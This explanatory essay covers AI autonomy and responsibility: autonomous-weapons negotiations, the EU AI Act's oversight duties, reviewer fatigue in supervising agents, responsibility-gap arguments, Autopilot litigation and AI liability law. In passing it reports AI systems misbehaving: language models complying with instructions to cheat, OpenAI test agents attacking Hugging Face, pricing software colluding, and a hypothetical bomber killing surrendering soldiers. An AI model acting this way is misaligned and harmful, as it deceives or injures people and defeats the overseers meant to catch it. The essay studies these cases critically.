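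The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. According to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair told a preparatory meeting that the agreed elements include human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and a requirement that people be able to understand the weapon's use and likely effects. The last requirement resembles part of the tracing condition.

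Austria said at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute, including deleting important paragraphs. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had welcomed the draft elements but said several critical ones were missing. Russia agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. Under that approach, a state could presumably claim that an officer with a light and a button was in control.

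The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, since the parties had previously only discussed elements of an instrument and have now agreed to write one, but a single country can still prevent it from becoming law.

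### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which excludes military systems, defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". This covers both a program that only recommends job applicants and one that rejects them without human review, so the definition doesn't separate tools from autonomous machines. The Act's strictest duties depend mainly on what a system is for, such as hiring or deciding who gets credit. That is sensible, because an applicant can lose a job through a bad recommendation as easily as through an automatic rejection.

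Autonomy matters again once a system counts as high-risk, because its provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and context. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, guard against relying on the system too much, and intervene or override it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

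### Whether people can supervise agents

A provider could build every control the Act requires and still find that the overseer doesn't use them well. In a position paper from August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argue that current AI agents wear out the people who are supposed to oversee them. The paper collects other researchers' findings and doesn't report a new experiment.

Someone using an agent has to check its work while doing her own, and the agent can produce plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them. People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, have assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct because it passed its tests.

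Mitchell and colleagues also conclude that overseeing an agent slowly damages the abilities that oversight requires. They draw on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared to take over when it fails.

The evidence is better for fatigue than for lost skill. Anthropic's testers became much less likely to reject planted dangerous commands as a session went on, and people don't lose the ability to recognise such commands within a single session. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because a tired supervisor needs a break, while one who has lost her skill needs regular practice without the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both remedies.

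Adding a second supervisor may achieve less than people expect. If two reviewers worked independently and each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, the overall rate in Anthropic's experiment, together they would catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%. They would catch fewer if they often missed the same ones. It seems better to ask people for fewer, more important decisions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a unit of work before anyone reviews it, and having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's. They also propose planting known errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. However, they warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may use the results for other purposes.

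They also worry about training. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may produce agents that sound more confident. This mechanism is plausible, but they present it only as a possibility.

Some may object that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for its user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. That difference is real, but experienced users of Claude Code have already adapted to some extent by approving fewer actions individually and interrupting more often. Planting errors in the agent's work could help to show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

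### Separate rules for automation and augmentation

La Malfa and colleagues argue that organisations should govern automation and augmentation separately. Among the scenarios their language model generated, 97% of those about fading skills involved an agent assisting a worker, while about 91% of those about financial loss involved an agent doing the task alone. They recommend fail-safes, audit trails and incident response plans for automation. For augmentation, they recommend regular skill assessments, a protected right to override the agent, and work that involves more than approving its suggestions.

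These recommendations make sense whether or not the scenarios are realistic, since an emergency stop won't restore an analyst's judgement and a skills test won't halt a runaway trading program. But as La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge, many real arrangements fall between the two kinds. An agent may assist a worker in the morning and do the same task alone during her lunch break, so her employer would need both sets of safeguards.

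Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that if regulators restrict only autonomous systems, companies can get round the restriction by having people work with the same technology. Suppose a law forbids software from rejecting loan applicants by itself. A bank could hire a clerk to confirm the software's decisions and tell the regulator that the software only assists him. If he has to confirm 600 decisions in an eight-hour day, he has 48 seconds for each, with no breaks, so in practice the software still decides. The regulator could test for this by adding some applications that the software wrongly rejects and counting how many the clerk approves.

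## Deciding who answers for harm

Suppose the bank's software wrongly rejects a mortgage application, the clerk confirms the rejection within his 48 seconds, and the applicant loses the house she wanted to buy. The bank may blame the clerk, whose name is on the decision, and the clerk may blame the software.

Philosophers usually say that a person deserves blame for a harm only if she meets two conditions. She must have had *control*, meaning she could have chosen to act differently. She must also have had *knowledge* of the relevant facts, or have been at fault for not finding them out. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) requires that a person know the particular facts, decide freely and have suitable alternatives to choose from.

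The clerk barely meets either condition. He can't learn much about an applicant in 48 seconds, and if he takes longer he will miss his quota. The manager who set the quota could have chosen a lower one, and she could have worked out by simple division how little time it left him. She seems more to blame than he does, although she never saw the application.

A person can owe compensation for a harm without deserving blame for it. In many countries, a dog's owner must pay for a bite even if she took every precaution, a rule known as *strict liability*. A *responsibility gap* occurs when someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no person meets the conditions for blame. Strict liability can ensure that the victim of such a harm is compensated, but it doesn't make anyone blameworthy.

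### A tool's user and its maker

For ordinary machines, Matthias assigns responsibility according to whether the machine worked as its manufacturer specified. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down her house is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode. He thinks an operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user, who can then predict how the device will behave.

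Sometimes nobody is responsible for harm. Matthias imagines a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody deserves blame, and society bears the loss. This isn't a responsibility gap, because nobody even seems to deserve blame.

The rule about specifications works for candles, but it favours makers because they write the specifications. When the nurse typed 10 instead of 1, her pump was working as specified. If the maker knew that nurses often made this mistake and could cheaply have added a dose limit, it should share the fault with her. Courts therefore also ask whether a design was reasonably safe, and they can divide fault between the user and the maker.

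In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury in Miami decided who was responsible for a fatal crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, an SAE level 2 system that requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car crossed a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

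In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

| | Total loss | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
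| Benavides's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Both | $129 million | $42.6 million |

The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla therefore owes about $242.6 million, although the jury thought the driver was twice as much to blame. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately and wasn't a defendant.

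The plaintiffs argued that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one, monitored their attention with a camera, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that these features weren't standard in 2019 and that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. It adds that a car that brakes for things beside the road may brake needlessly and cause a crash behind it.

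That last objection is good, but it applies only to the braking. Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads wouldn't make a car stop for phantoms. It is harder to say whether a restriction would have saved anyone, since McGee might have reached for his phone in any car. But he testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid a collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*), and a driver who believes this is more likely to take his eyes off the road. The judge also noted that the warnings might be hard to find in a manual on the car's touchscreen, which weakens the claim that the manual gave McGee the knowledge he needed.

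It also matters whether the victims chose to use the technology. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides and Angulo had not chosen to use Autopilot, so nobody could say they had accepted its risks.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to overturn it or to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce Tesla's bill to about $170 million. On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal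 Crash Verdict*).

### When a device changes what someone can answer for

An augmentation can directly affect a person's control and knowledge. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) study this for extenders that use AI in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*. They hold that a moral agent must be able to choose freely and to deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons. She must also be motivated and able to act on the result. These capacities come in degrees, and someone may have them in one area of life and lack them in another.

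They imagine six people whose devices make a difference.

| Person | Device | Suggested effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mari, who has severe borderline personality disorder | A shirt that helps to control impulses | She becomes able to choose freely |
| Riku, who can't read other people's emotions | A helmet that detects emotions | He can take other people's feelings into account |
| Lisa, who has depression | A pump that releases mood-raising chemicals at critical moments | She becomes motivated to do what she judges right |
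| Reko, who has a busy schedule | An assistant that plans his day and suggests replies | He loses control of his choices |
| Jari, who wants a better memory | A memory enhancer that sometimes invents events | He deliberates from false beliefs |
| Sari, who is tired of being good | A "moral enhancer" that makes hard decisions for her | She loses her own motivation to do right |

Telakivi and colleagues conclude that the devices enable the first three people to be moral agents in new areas and undermine the moral agency of the others. The first claim is convincing. If Riku upsets a colleague without noticing, it would be unfair to blame him for not apologising. Once the helmet shows him that she is upset, he no longer has the excuse of not knowing.

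The other three cases don't all support the same conclusion. An *excuse* removes blame for a particular act, while an *exemption* applies to someone who can't be held responsible at all, at least in some area. If Jari refuses to lend his brother money because he "remembers" a theft that never happened, he may have an excuse. But he is still deliberating, and he can change his mind if his brother shows him proof. Reko is exempt only if he can't ignore the assistant's prompts. Otherwise he is like a man who always does what his wife suggests but can still be blamed for missing his daughter's concert.

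Sari's case is the weakest. People who stop caring about doing right don't usually escape blame for doing wrong, and she bought the device because she wanted to put in less effort. Telakivi and colleagues do say the verdict depends partly on whether someone chose the device and knew its risks. This resembles the tracing condition, which also depends on an earlier choice.

A device may also give someone more to answer for by giving her more knowledge, without changing her status as a moral agent. In one example, Telakivi and colleagues describe a taxi driver who can hardly find her way around a city without her navigation app. She was a responsible adult before she got the app and remains one. But if it displays the speed limit, she can no longer excuse speeding by saying that she missed the sign.

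The same paper describes Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD whose anxiety sometimes drives him to bully his teammates. His coach praises him when he stays calm and attributes his outbursts to the condition. Then Ilari gets a smartwatch that detects an approaching attack and reminds him how to calm down. Staying calm now takes less effort, so perhaps it deserves less praise. It would be odd to call this a loss, since most people get no praise for not hitting their teammates. Ilari gains because the coach can now expect the same of him as of everyone else, and can reasonably be angry if Ilari feels the warning and ignores it.

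### A word the speaker didn't choose

Brain–computer interfaces raise harder questions because they can alter an act after a person has decided on it. Suppose the paralysed woman with the speech synthesiser gets a call from her son's babysitter, who asks what he can't eat. She tries to say "walnuts", but the language model in her interface predicts a more common allergy, and the synthesiser says "peanuts". The babysitter gives the boy walnut cake, and he ends up in hospital.

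The woman deserves blame for the wrong word if she heard the mistake and let it stand because corrections are tiring, but not if the babysitter hung up before she could correct it. In an intermediate case, she knew that the software often replaces unusual words and that she could spell out anything important letter by letter. Her fault would then be using the fast setting for a question about allergies. The maker would share the fault if it knew about such errors and never offered a way to confirm a word before the synthesiser spoke.

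None of this requires deciding whether the interface is part of her. Telakivi and colleagues point out that people tend to include a device in the agent when it helps and to treat it as an outside obstacle when it causes trouble. They think this difference in treatment may be justified, because an agent consists partly of the capacities that make her an agent. But it could also let users take credit for everything that goes well and blame the device for the rest. Asking what she could control and what she knew avoids this problem.

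She could also insult the babysitter on purpose and blame the software. Engineers might be able to check her claim by looking at what the interface decoded before the language model changed it. But that record is so private that an investigator should need her permission, or a very good reason, to read it.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

With autonomous machines, the maker and the user may both lack control at the moment of harm. Matthias was writing about machines that go on learning after their release, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

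1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, in response to surroundings its makers couldn't foresee.
3. So neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do on a particular occasion.
4. So it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does then.
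5. Society can't realistically give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

He concludes that the traditional rules leave nobody to hold responsible for a growing class of harms. One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost to his company. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The manufacturer may even have proved that waiting times will improve in the long run, but a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors while it learns.

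Most current AI models have fixed weights once released, so the second step doesn't describe them well. The argument still holds, because their makers can't predict everything the models will do.

The step from 3 to 4 is less secure. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted that this executive would wait for half an hour, but it could have predicted that somebody would, and it could have programmed the system to send a lift to anyone who had waited five minutes. A bus company doesn't know which of its brakes will fail next, yet we blame it for skipping inspections. Matthias rejects the appeal to statistical predictions because they don't guarantee that a particular machine won't err. He grants in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising the danger, but he calls this a different point. It seems to be the main one, since people often deserve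 blame for taking a risk without knowing exactly how things will go wrong.

In another of his examples, a robot pet learns to save its battery by galloping, and it injures a child. Even if the makers did not foresee galloping, anyone who lets a robot experiment with its gait in a home with children should expect that it might speed up, and can limit its speed. A harm of a kind that no careful person would have considered seems more like the loss of the vehicle on Mars, and there is less reason to think that anyone deserves blame for it.

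A gap in responsibility can still arise when many people each contribute a little. One engineer may have chosen the learning method and another the sensors, while a third person sold the robot to families. Each may have acted reasonably given what she knew, even though together they knew enough to see the danger. This can also happen with a bridge, so machine learning isn't the cause, but it is probably more common with machines whose components come from many companies.

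### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar idea to war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft does this for reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, and not because it has malfunctioned or mistaken them for someone else. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime.

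Sparrow's argument has these steps:

1. A war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers aren't responsible if they warned the army about the aircraft's limitations, or if it has learned to make choices they could neither predict nor control. He compares them to parents whose children have left home.
3. The commanding officer isn't responsible either, because her orders influence the aircraft but don't determine what it attacks.
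4. The aircraft can't be responsible, because holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and it can't suffer.
5. So nobody can justly be held responsible, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

He defends the first step by saying that an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. He holds that relatives are owed at least an explanation of who decided on the death and why. He accepts that accidents happen in war and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

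Adding a human who approves each attack would avoid the problem for now. But he expects armies to remove that person eventually, because battles are getting faster and an enemy can jam the radio link. He also points out that building a machine that could suffer wouldn't help. We would then have to care about its death as much as a soldier's, and armies want robots largely to avoid losing soldiers.

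The third step is the most doubtful. Sparrow admits that existing weapons resemble long-range artillery, where an officer accepts the risk of a stray shell when she gives the order to fire. He thinks this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets. But "chooses" has two senses here. In the functional sense used for autonomous machines, a weapon chooses when it selects a target by criteria that people gave it. An officer who knows how well those criteria work can be responsible for relying on them. In Sparrow's stronger sense, the weapon acts on ends that are in some sense its own. His argument is more plausible for such weapons, but he doesn't claim that anyone has built one.

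He supports the argument with a comparison to child soldiers, who can act independently but don't fully understand the moral meaning of what they do. He says that when they kill civilians, nobody is responsible. This seems wrong about their commanders. International law treats recruiting children under 15 as a war crime, and a commander who gives a ten-year-old a rifle and sends him into a village bears a great deal of responsibility, even if he can't predict whom the boy will shoot.

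In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree that somebody must be responsible, but suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept a "blank check" in advance. A general might agree to answer for whatever the aircraft did. This reduces the unfairness that worries Sparrow, since the general would have volunteered, and gives her a strong reason to test the aircraft properly. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make her guilty, just as a mother who promises to pay for any windows her son breaks hasn't broken them herself. If the aircraft bombs the soldiers despite all the general's precautions, punishing her will look like a formality.

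### Doubts about the gap

In a 2018 article, *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm accepts that driverless cars and autonomous weapons are agents of a limited kind but denies that they act independently. People set their goals, supervise them and can change or withdraw them. He therefore sees the machine as a collaborator under human direction and looks for responsibility among the people who direct it. Similarly, if a man plans a robbery and sends his young nephew through the window, we hold the man responsible even though the boy did most of the work.

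Nyholm's view fits many cases better than the idea of a machine acting on its own. OpenAI never told its agents to attack Hugging Face, for instance, but it designed their tests and decided to restart them after a warning sign. But the view doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among the people involved. Both a passenger and an engineer can direct a driverless car, the passenger by choosing its destination without knowing how it drives, and the engineer by rewriting its software without knowing where it is going. Only the engineer's kind of control is likely to matter in deciding who answers for a crash.

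Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technology. People hold one another responsible in several ways, including by demanding an explanation, by judging what an act reveals about someone's character, and by imposing a penalty. One of these may make sense when another would not. Tigard thinks some of these practices can even apply to machines, since we can correct or restrict a system that behaves badly. This is helpful, but a critic might say that it avoids Sparrow's question. The dead soldiers' relatives could get a full explanation and see the aircraft scrapped, and still feel that nobody had answered for a crime.

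In a 2022 article, Peter Königs challenges people who worry about responsibility gaps to specify when they occur and explain what is bad about them. One answer is that potential wrongdoers will be less careful if nobody can be blamed. But lawmakers can use fines and strict liability to encourage care without establishing anyone's guilt. Another answer is that a gap wrongs the victims, as Sparrow believes. This does not persuade Königs either. If a new weapon killed far fewer civilians than human soldiers do, it would be strange to tell civilians that they should prefer the soldiers because someone could then be prosecuted.

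The last point depends on the weapon actually being safer, and an army has reasons to exaggerate its safety. Fines also don't fully replace blame. Bereaved people often want someone to admit fault, and a company can pay a fine without doing so.

### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite mistake, blaming someone heavily for harm they had little control over. She calls this person a *moral crumple zone* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company that made it.

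One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Their errors contributed to the crash, but so did the faulty sensors and the decisions that had left them unprepared.

In a more recent case, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before hitting her but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Investigators found that its software made no allowance for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been streaming a television show on her phone,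 pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' probation.

Vasquez did have some control, because she could have braked. A person can be at fault and still be a moral crumple zone. Her fault can hide other people's, including that of managers who put one person in a car for hours with almost nothing to do and expected her to stay alert. The bank clerk is in a similar position but has even less control. Responsibility seems least likely to be assigned to the wrong people when an investigator first asks who could most easily have prevented the harm, and only then who was nearest to it.

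### Delegating a lie

In the cases so far, nobody wanted the machine to do wrong. But a person may hand over a task partly because she would rather not know how the machine does it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this with 13 experiments in four main studies.

In the first study, 597 people in the United States each saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent per point reported. Reporting honestly earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other groups had to let a program report for them, and each group instructed it in a different way. A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional, and about half chose it. The results were similar.

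| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| They chose one of three sets of examples to train the program | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of cheating. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" can't avoid noticing that she is telling the program to lie, while someone using the dial only has to ask for more profit.

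The 15% is less striking than it looks, because the dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest. Random choices would have been honest 14% of the time with the dial and 33% of the time with the three sets of examples. Participants presumably didn't choose at random, and the results held up when Köbis and colleagues measured the size of the lies instead. But the number of dishonest options probably explains some of the difference between the groups. The stakes were also tiny, and people might be more careful, or more tempted, with larger sums.

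In a third study, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. There was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. When the instructions called for full cheating, three of the four language models tested complied 98% of the time and the fourth 79%, while about half of the human agents refused, even though they lost money by doing so.

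The last study used a task closer to tax evasion, in which people could hide earnings from a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The machines again followed instructions to cheat fully more often than humans did, though less often than in the dice task. People instructing a machine intended it to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for those instructing a person.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All have since been superseded, so the compliance rates may not apply to current systems. Warnings helped, but general reminders about honesty often weren't enough. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions, which someone who wants to cheat is unlikely to add.

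*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating to artificial agents made people behave more prosocially in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people who delegated to other humans tended to choose those who would donate least. So the temptation to have someone else act selfishly on one's behalf is older than AI, and its strength depends on the task.

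These experiments suggest that the responsibility gap may be something people arrange for their own benefit more than a fact about machines. A landlord who tells his pricing software to maximise rent may not know that it will collude with his competitors' software. But if he chose the "maximum" setting because he preferred not to ask what it would do, his ignorance is his own doing and doesn't excuse him. The designer of the settings also deserves some blame if she could have shown him what each one did.

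### What the law does

Courts have generally been reluctant to let companies avoid liability by blaming their machines. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its actual policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow claims after travel.

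The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal took Air Canada to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Decisions of this small-claims tribunal don't bind other courts, but the reasoning is easy to accept because the customer had no way to know which part of the website to believe.

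California has a similar rule in a statute, AB 316. Since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault, so the law doesn't make them liable for everything their systems do. For example, a company that runs a booking agent can't defend itself by saying that the agent decided to buy the ticket, but it can argue that the customer ignored three warnings.

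The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product whose makers can be liable for defects even if they weren't careless. Several of its rules deal with the problems Matthias raised. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they assess whether it is defective. A maker can't escape liability because a defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from software or updates within the maker's control. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either if it is likely, and the maker must then disprove it.

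The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, so the woman whose mortgage the bank rejected will have to rely on other law, such as national rules on negligence and discrimination. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have made claims like hers easier by letting courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

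Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns roles in advance. A company must apply to have a car authorised as self-driving and then answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, she can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or running a red light, but she must still insure it and take over when it properly signals her to. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victims of a crash first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

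Under this arrangement, a victim doesn't have to wait while lawyers argue about software, and the user-in-charge can't easily become a moral crumple zone. It works because a car is either authorised or not, and drivers can know which beforehand. A level 2 system like Autopilot would not be authorised, so McGee would have remained fully responsible for watching the road. The Act also restricts marketing that might lead people to think an unauthorised car can drive itself.

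Such a line is easier to draw for cars than for AI agents. Nobody authorises a booking agent to book hotels and flights under £500 on the condition that a competent adult supervises it. If the agent causes harm, a court may have to use permissions the customer clicked through months earlier to work out who was supposed to be supervising it.

### Electronic persons

If autonomous machines leave nobody responsible for harm, lawmakers could make the machines themselves liable. In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" who must make good any damage they cause. The resolution also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The Commission didn't take up the idea of electronic persons, and in 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems didn't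 need legal personality.

A legal person doesn't need a mind. Companies can own property, sign contracts and be sued, and lawmakers could give robots the same powers. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accept this in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) but argue that giving robots legal personality would be a mistake. A robot could harm people and have no money to compensate them, and its owners could use its legal status to avoid liability themselves. They cite the International Tin Council, an organisation of states that had its own legal personality. When it collapsed in 1985 with huge debts, its creditors could not recover the money from its member states in the English courts.

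Suppose a delivery company registers each of its robots as an electronic person and gives each one £5,000. One of them knocks down a cyclist, who can never work again and loses £400,000. If the robot alone is liable, she gets only £5,000. Parliament's proposal for compulsory insurance would solve this, but the company could just as well hold the insurance itself, and then the robot's personhood would add nothing to her compensation.

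Limited companies already shield their owners from liability to some extent, although courts sometimes make the owners pay. But a company acts through directors, who can be disqualified or sent to prison and usually want to avoid both. Bryson and colleagues doubt that any similar threat would work on a robot. A fine would affect a robot's behaviour only if someone had built it to avoid losing money, and it would be better to fine whoever built it.

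The case for electronic persons is probably strongest when an agent's owner can't be found and the agent runs on rented servers, paying its bills from its own account. A victim would want to claim that money, but might not need the agent to be a person to do so. Maritime law has long allowed people to bring a claim against a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay them, without anyone supposing that the ship was to blame.

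## Arranging work and social life around each kind

Liability law mostly applies after something has gone wrong, but employers and governments decide earlier whether a new machine will work with people or replace them. This choice depends less on the machine than one might expect. A bank can use the same lending software to advise experienced loan officers, or to replace them with a clerk who confirms 600 of the software's decisions a day.

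### Partners and clerks

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, took his title from biology. A fig tree depends on one species of insect to pollinate it, and the insect's larvae live and feed inside the tree's ovaries. He hoped that people and computers would come to depend on each other as closely. He contrasted this partnership with the "mechanically extended man", who supplies all the initiative while machinery extends his arm or eye, and with the "humanly extended machine", in which people, like the bank's clerk, do whatever engineers have failed to automate.

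In 1957 Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, though he knew that one person was an inadequate sample. Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech in noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating to make the results comparable, and then saw the answer in seconds. He proposed that computers do this preparatory work, while people set goals, form hypotheses, judge results and deal with very unlikely situations.

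Licklider didn't expect the partnership between people and computers to last. He thought machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most of what it does, and he gave people the job of setting goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines wouldn't do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. He figured this left five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. The length matters to anyone planning an education. If the partnership between doctors and computers lasts 15 years, a medical student who trains for it will spend most of her career working in some other way.

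Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, set out a more detailed programme. He imagined an architect designing a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The architect decides where the walls go, and the clerk redraws the view and calculates that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart listed four means of augmentation: artefacts, language, methods and training. He wanted to improve the trained person, artefacts, language and methods as one system, so a firm that only buys the screens has supplied one of the four means. He recommended pursuing the quickest gains first and using them to make further gains, starting with a system to help computer programmers.

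### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) treats the choice between augmentation and automation as a question of power. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson thinks researchers and companies put too much effort into making machines that imitate people.

Suppose a factory depends on the only technician who knows how to keep an old press running. Her employer can't take that knowledge from her, so she can ask for a raise and some say in how the factory runs. If an AI system learns to do the repairs from recordings of her work, the employer can own and copy the knowledge, and she loses her bargaining power. If the employer instead gives her a sensor that detects cracks she can't see, the factory gets more from her work and still needs her. Brynjolfsson bases this argument on the theory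 of incomplete contracts, in which control of an indispensable asset gives people bargaining power.

Automation could still make everyone richer if governments shared out the gains. But people whose work was no longer needed would struggle to stop their share from shrinking. Wealth also tends to bring political influence, so they might be trapped, unable to change the rules afterwards. Brynjolfsson compares the situation to free trade, where economists proposed that the winners compensate the workers who lost out, but the winners didn't do so.

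The comparison is worrying but doesn't show that the trap is inevitable. Retired people are rarely needed for production, yet in many countries they successfully defend their pensions by voting. But they have an advantage that displaced workers might lack, since most younger voters expect to retire one day.

Brynjolfsson thinks incentives currently favour automation too much. A researcher who copies a human ability knows in advance that the task is possible. A manager can swap a machine into one step of a process and measure the savings without redesigning anything. American tax law also favours automation. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on income from labour and 20% on long-term capital gains, and a company with no employees pays no payroll tax. He wants governments to remove or reverse this bias and to support training, because companies may need to spend nine dollars on people's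 skills and other intangibles for every dollar spent on machine learning.

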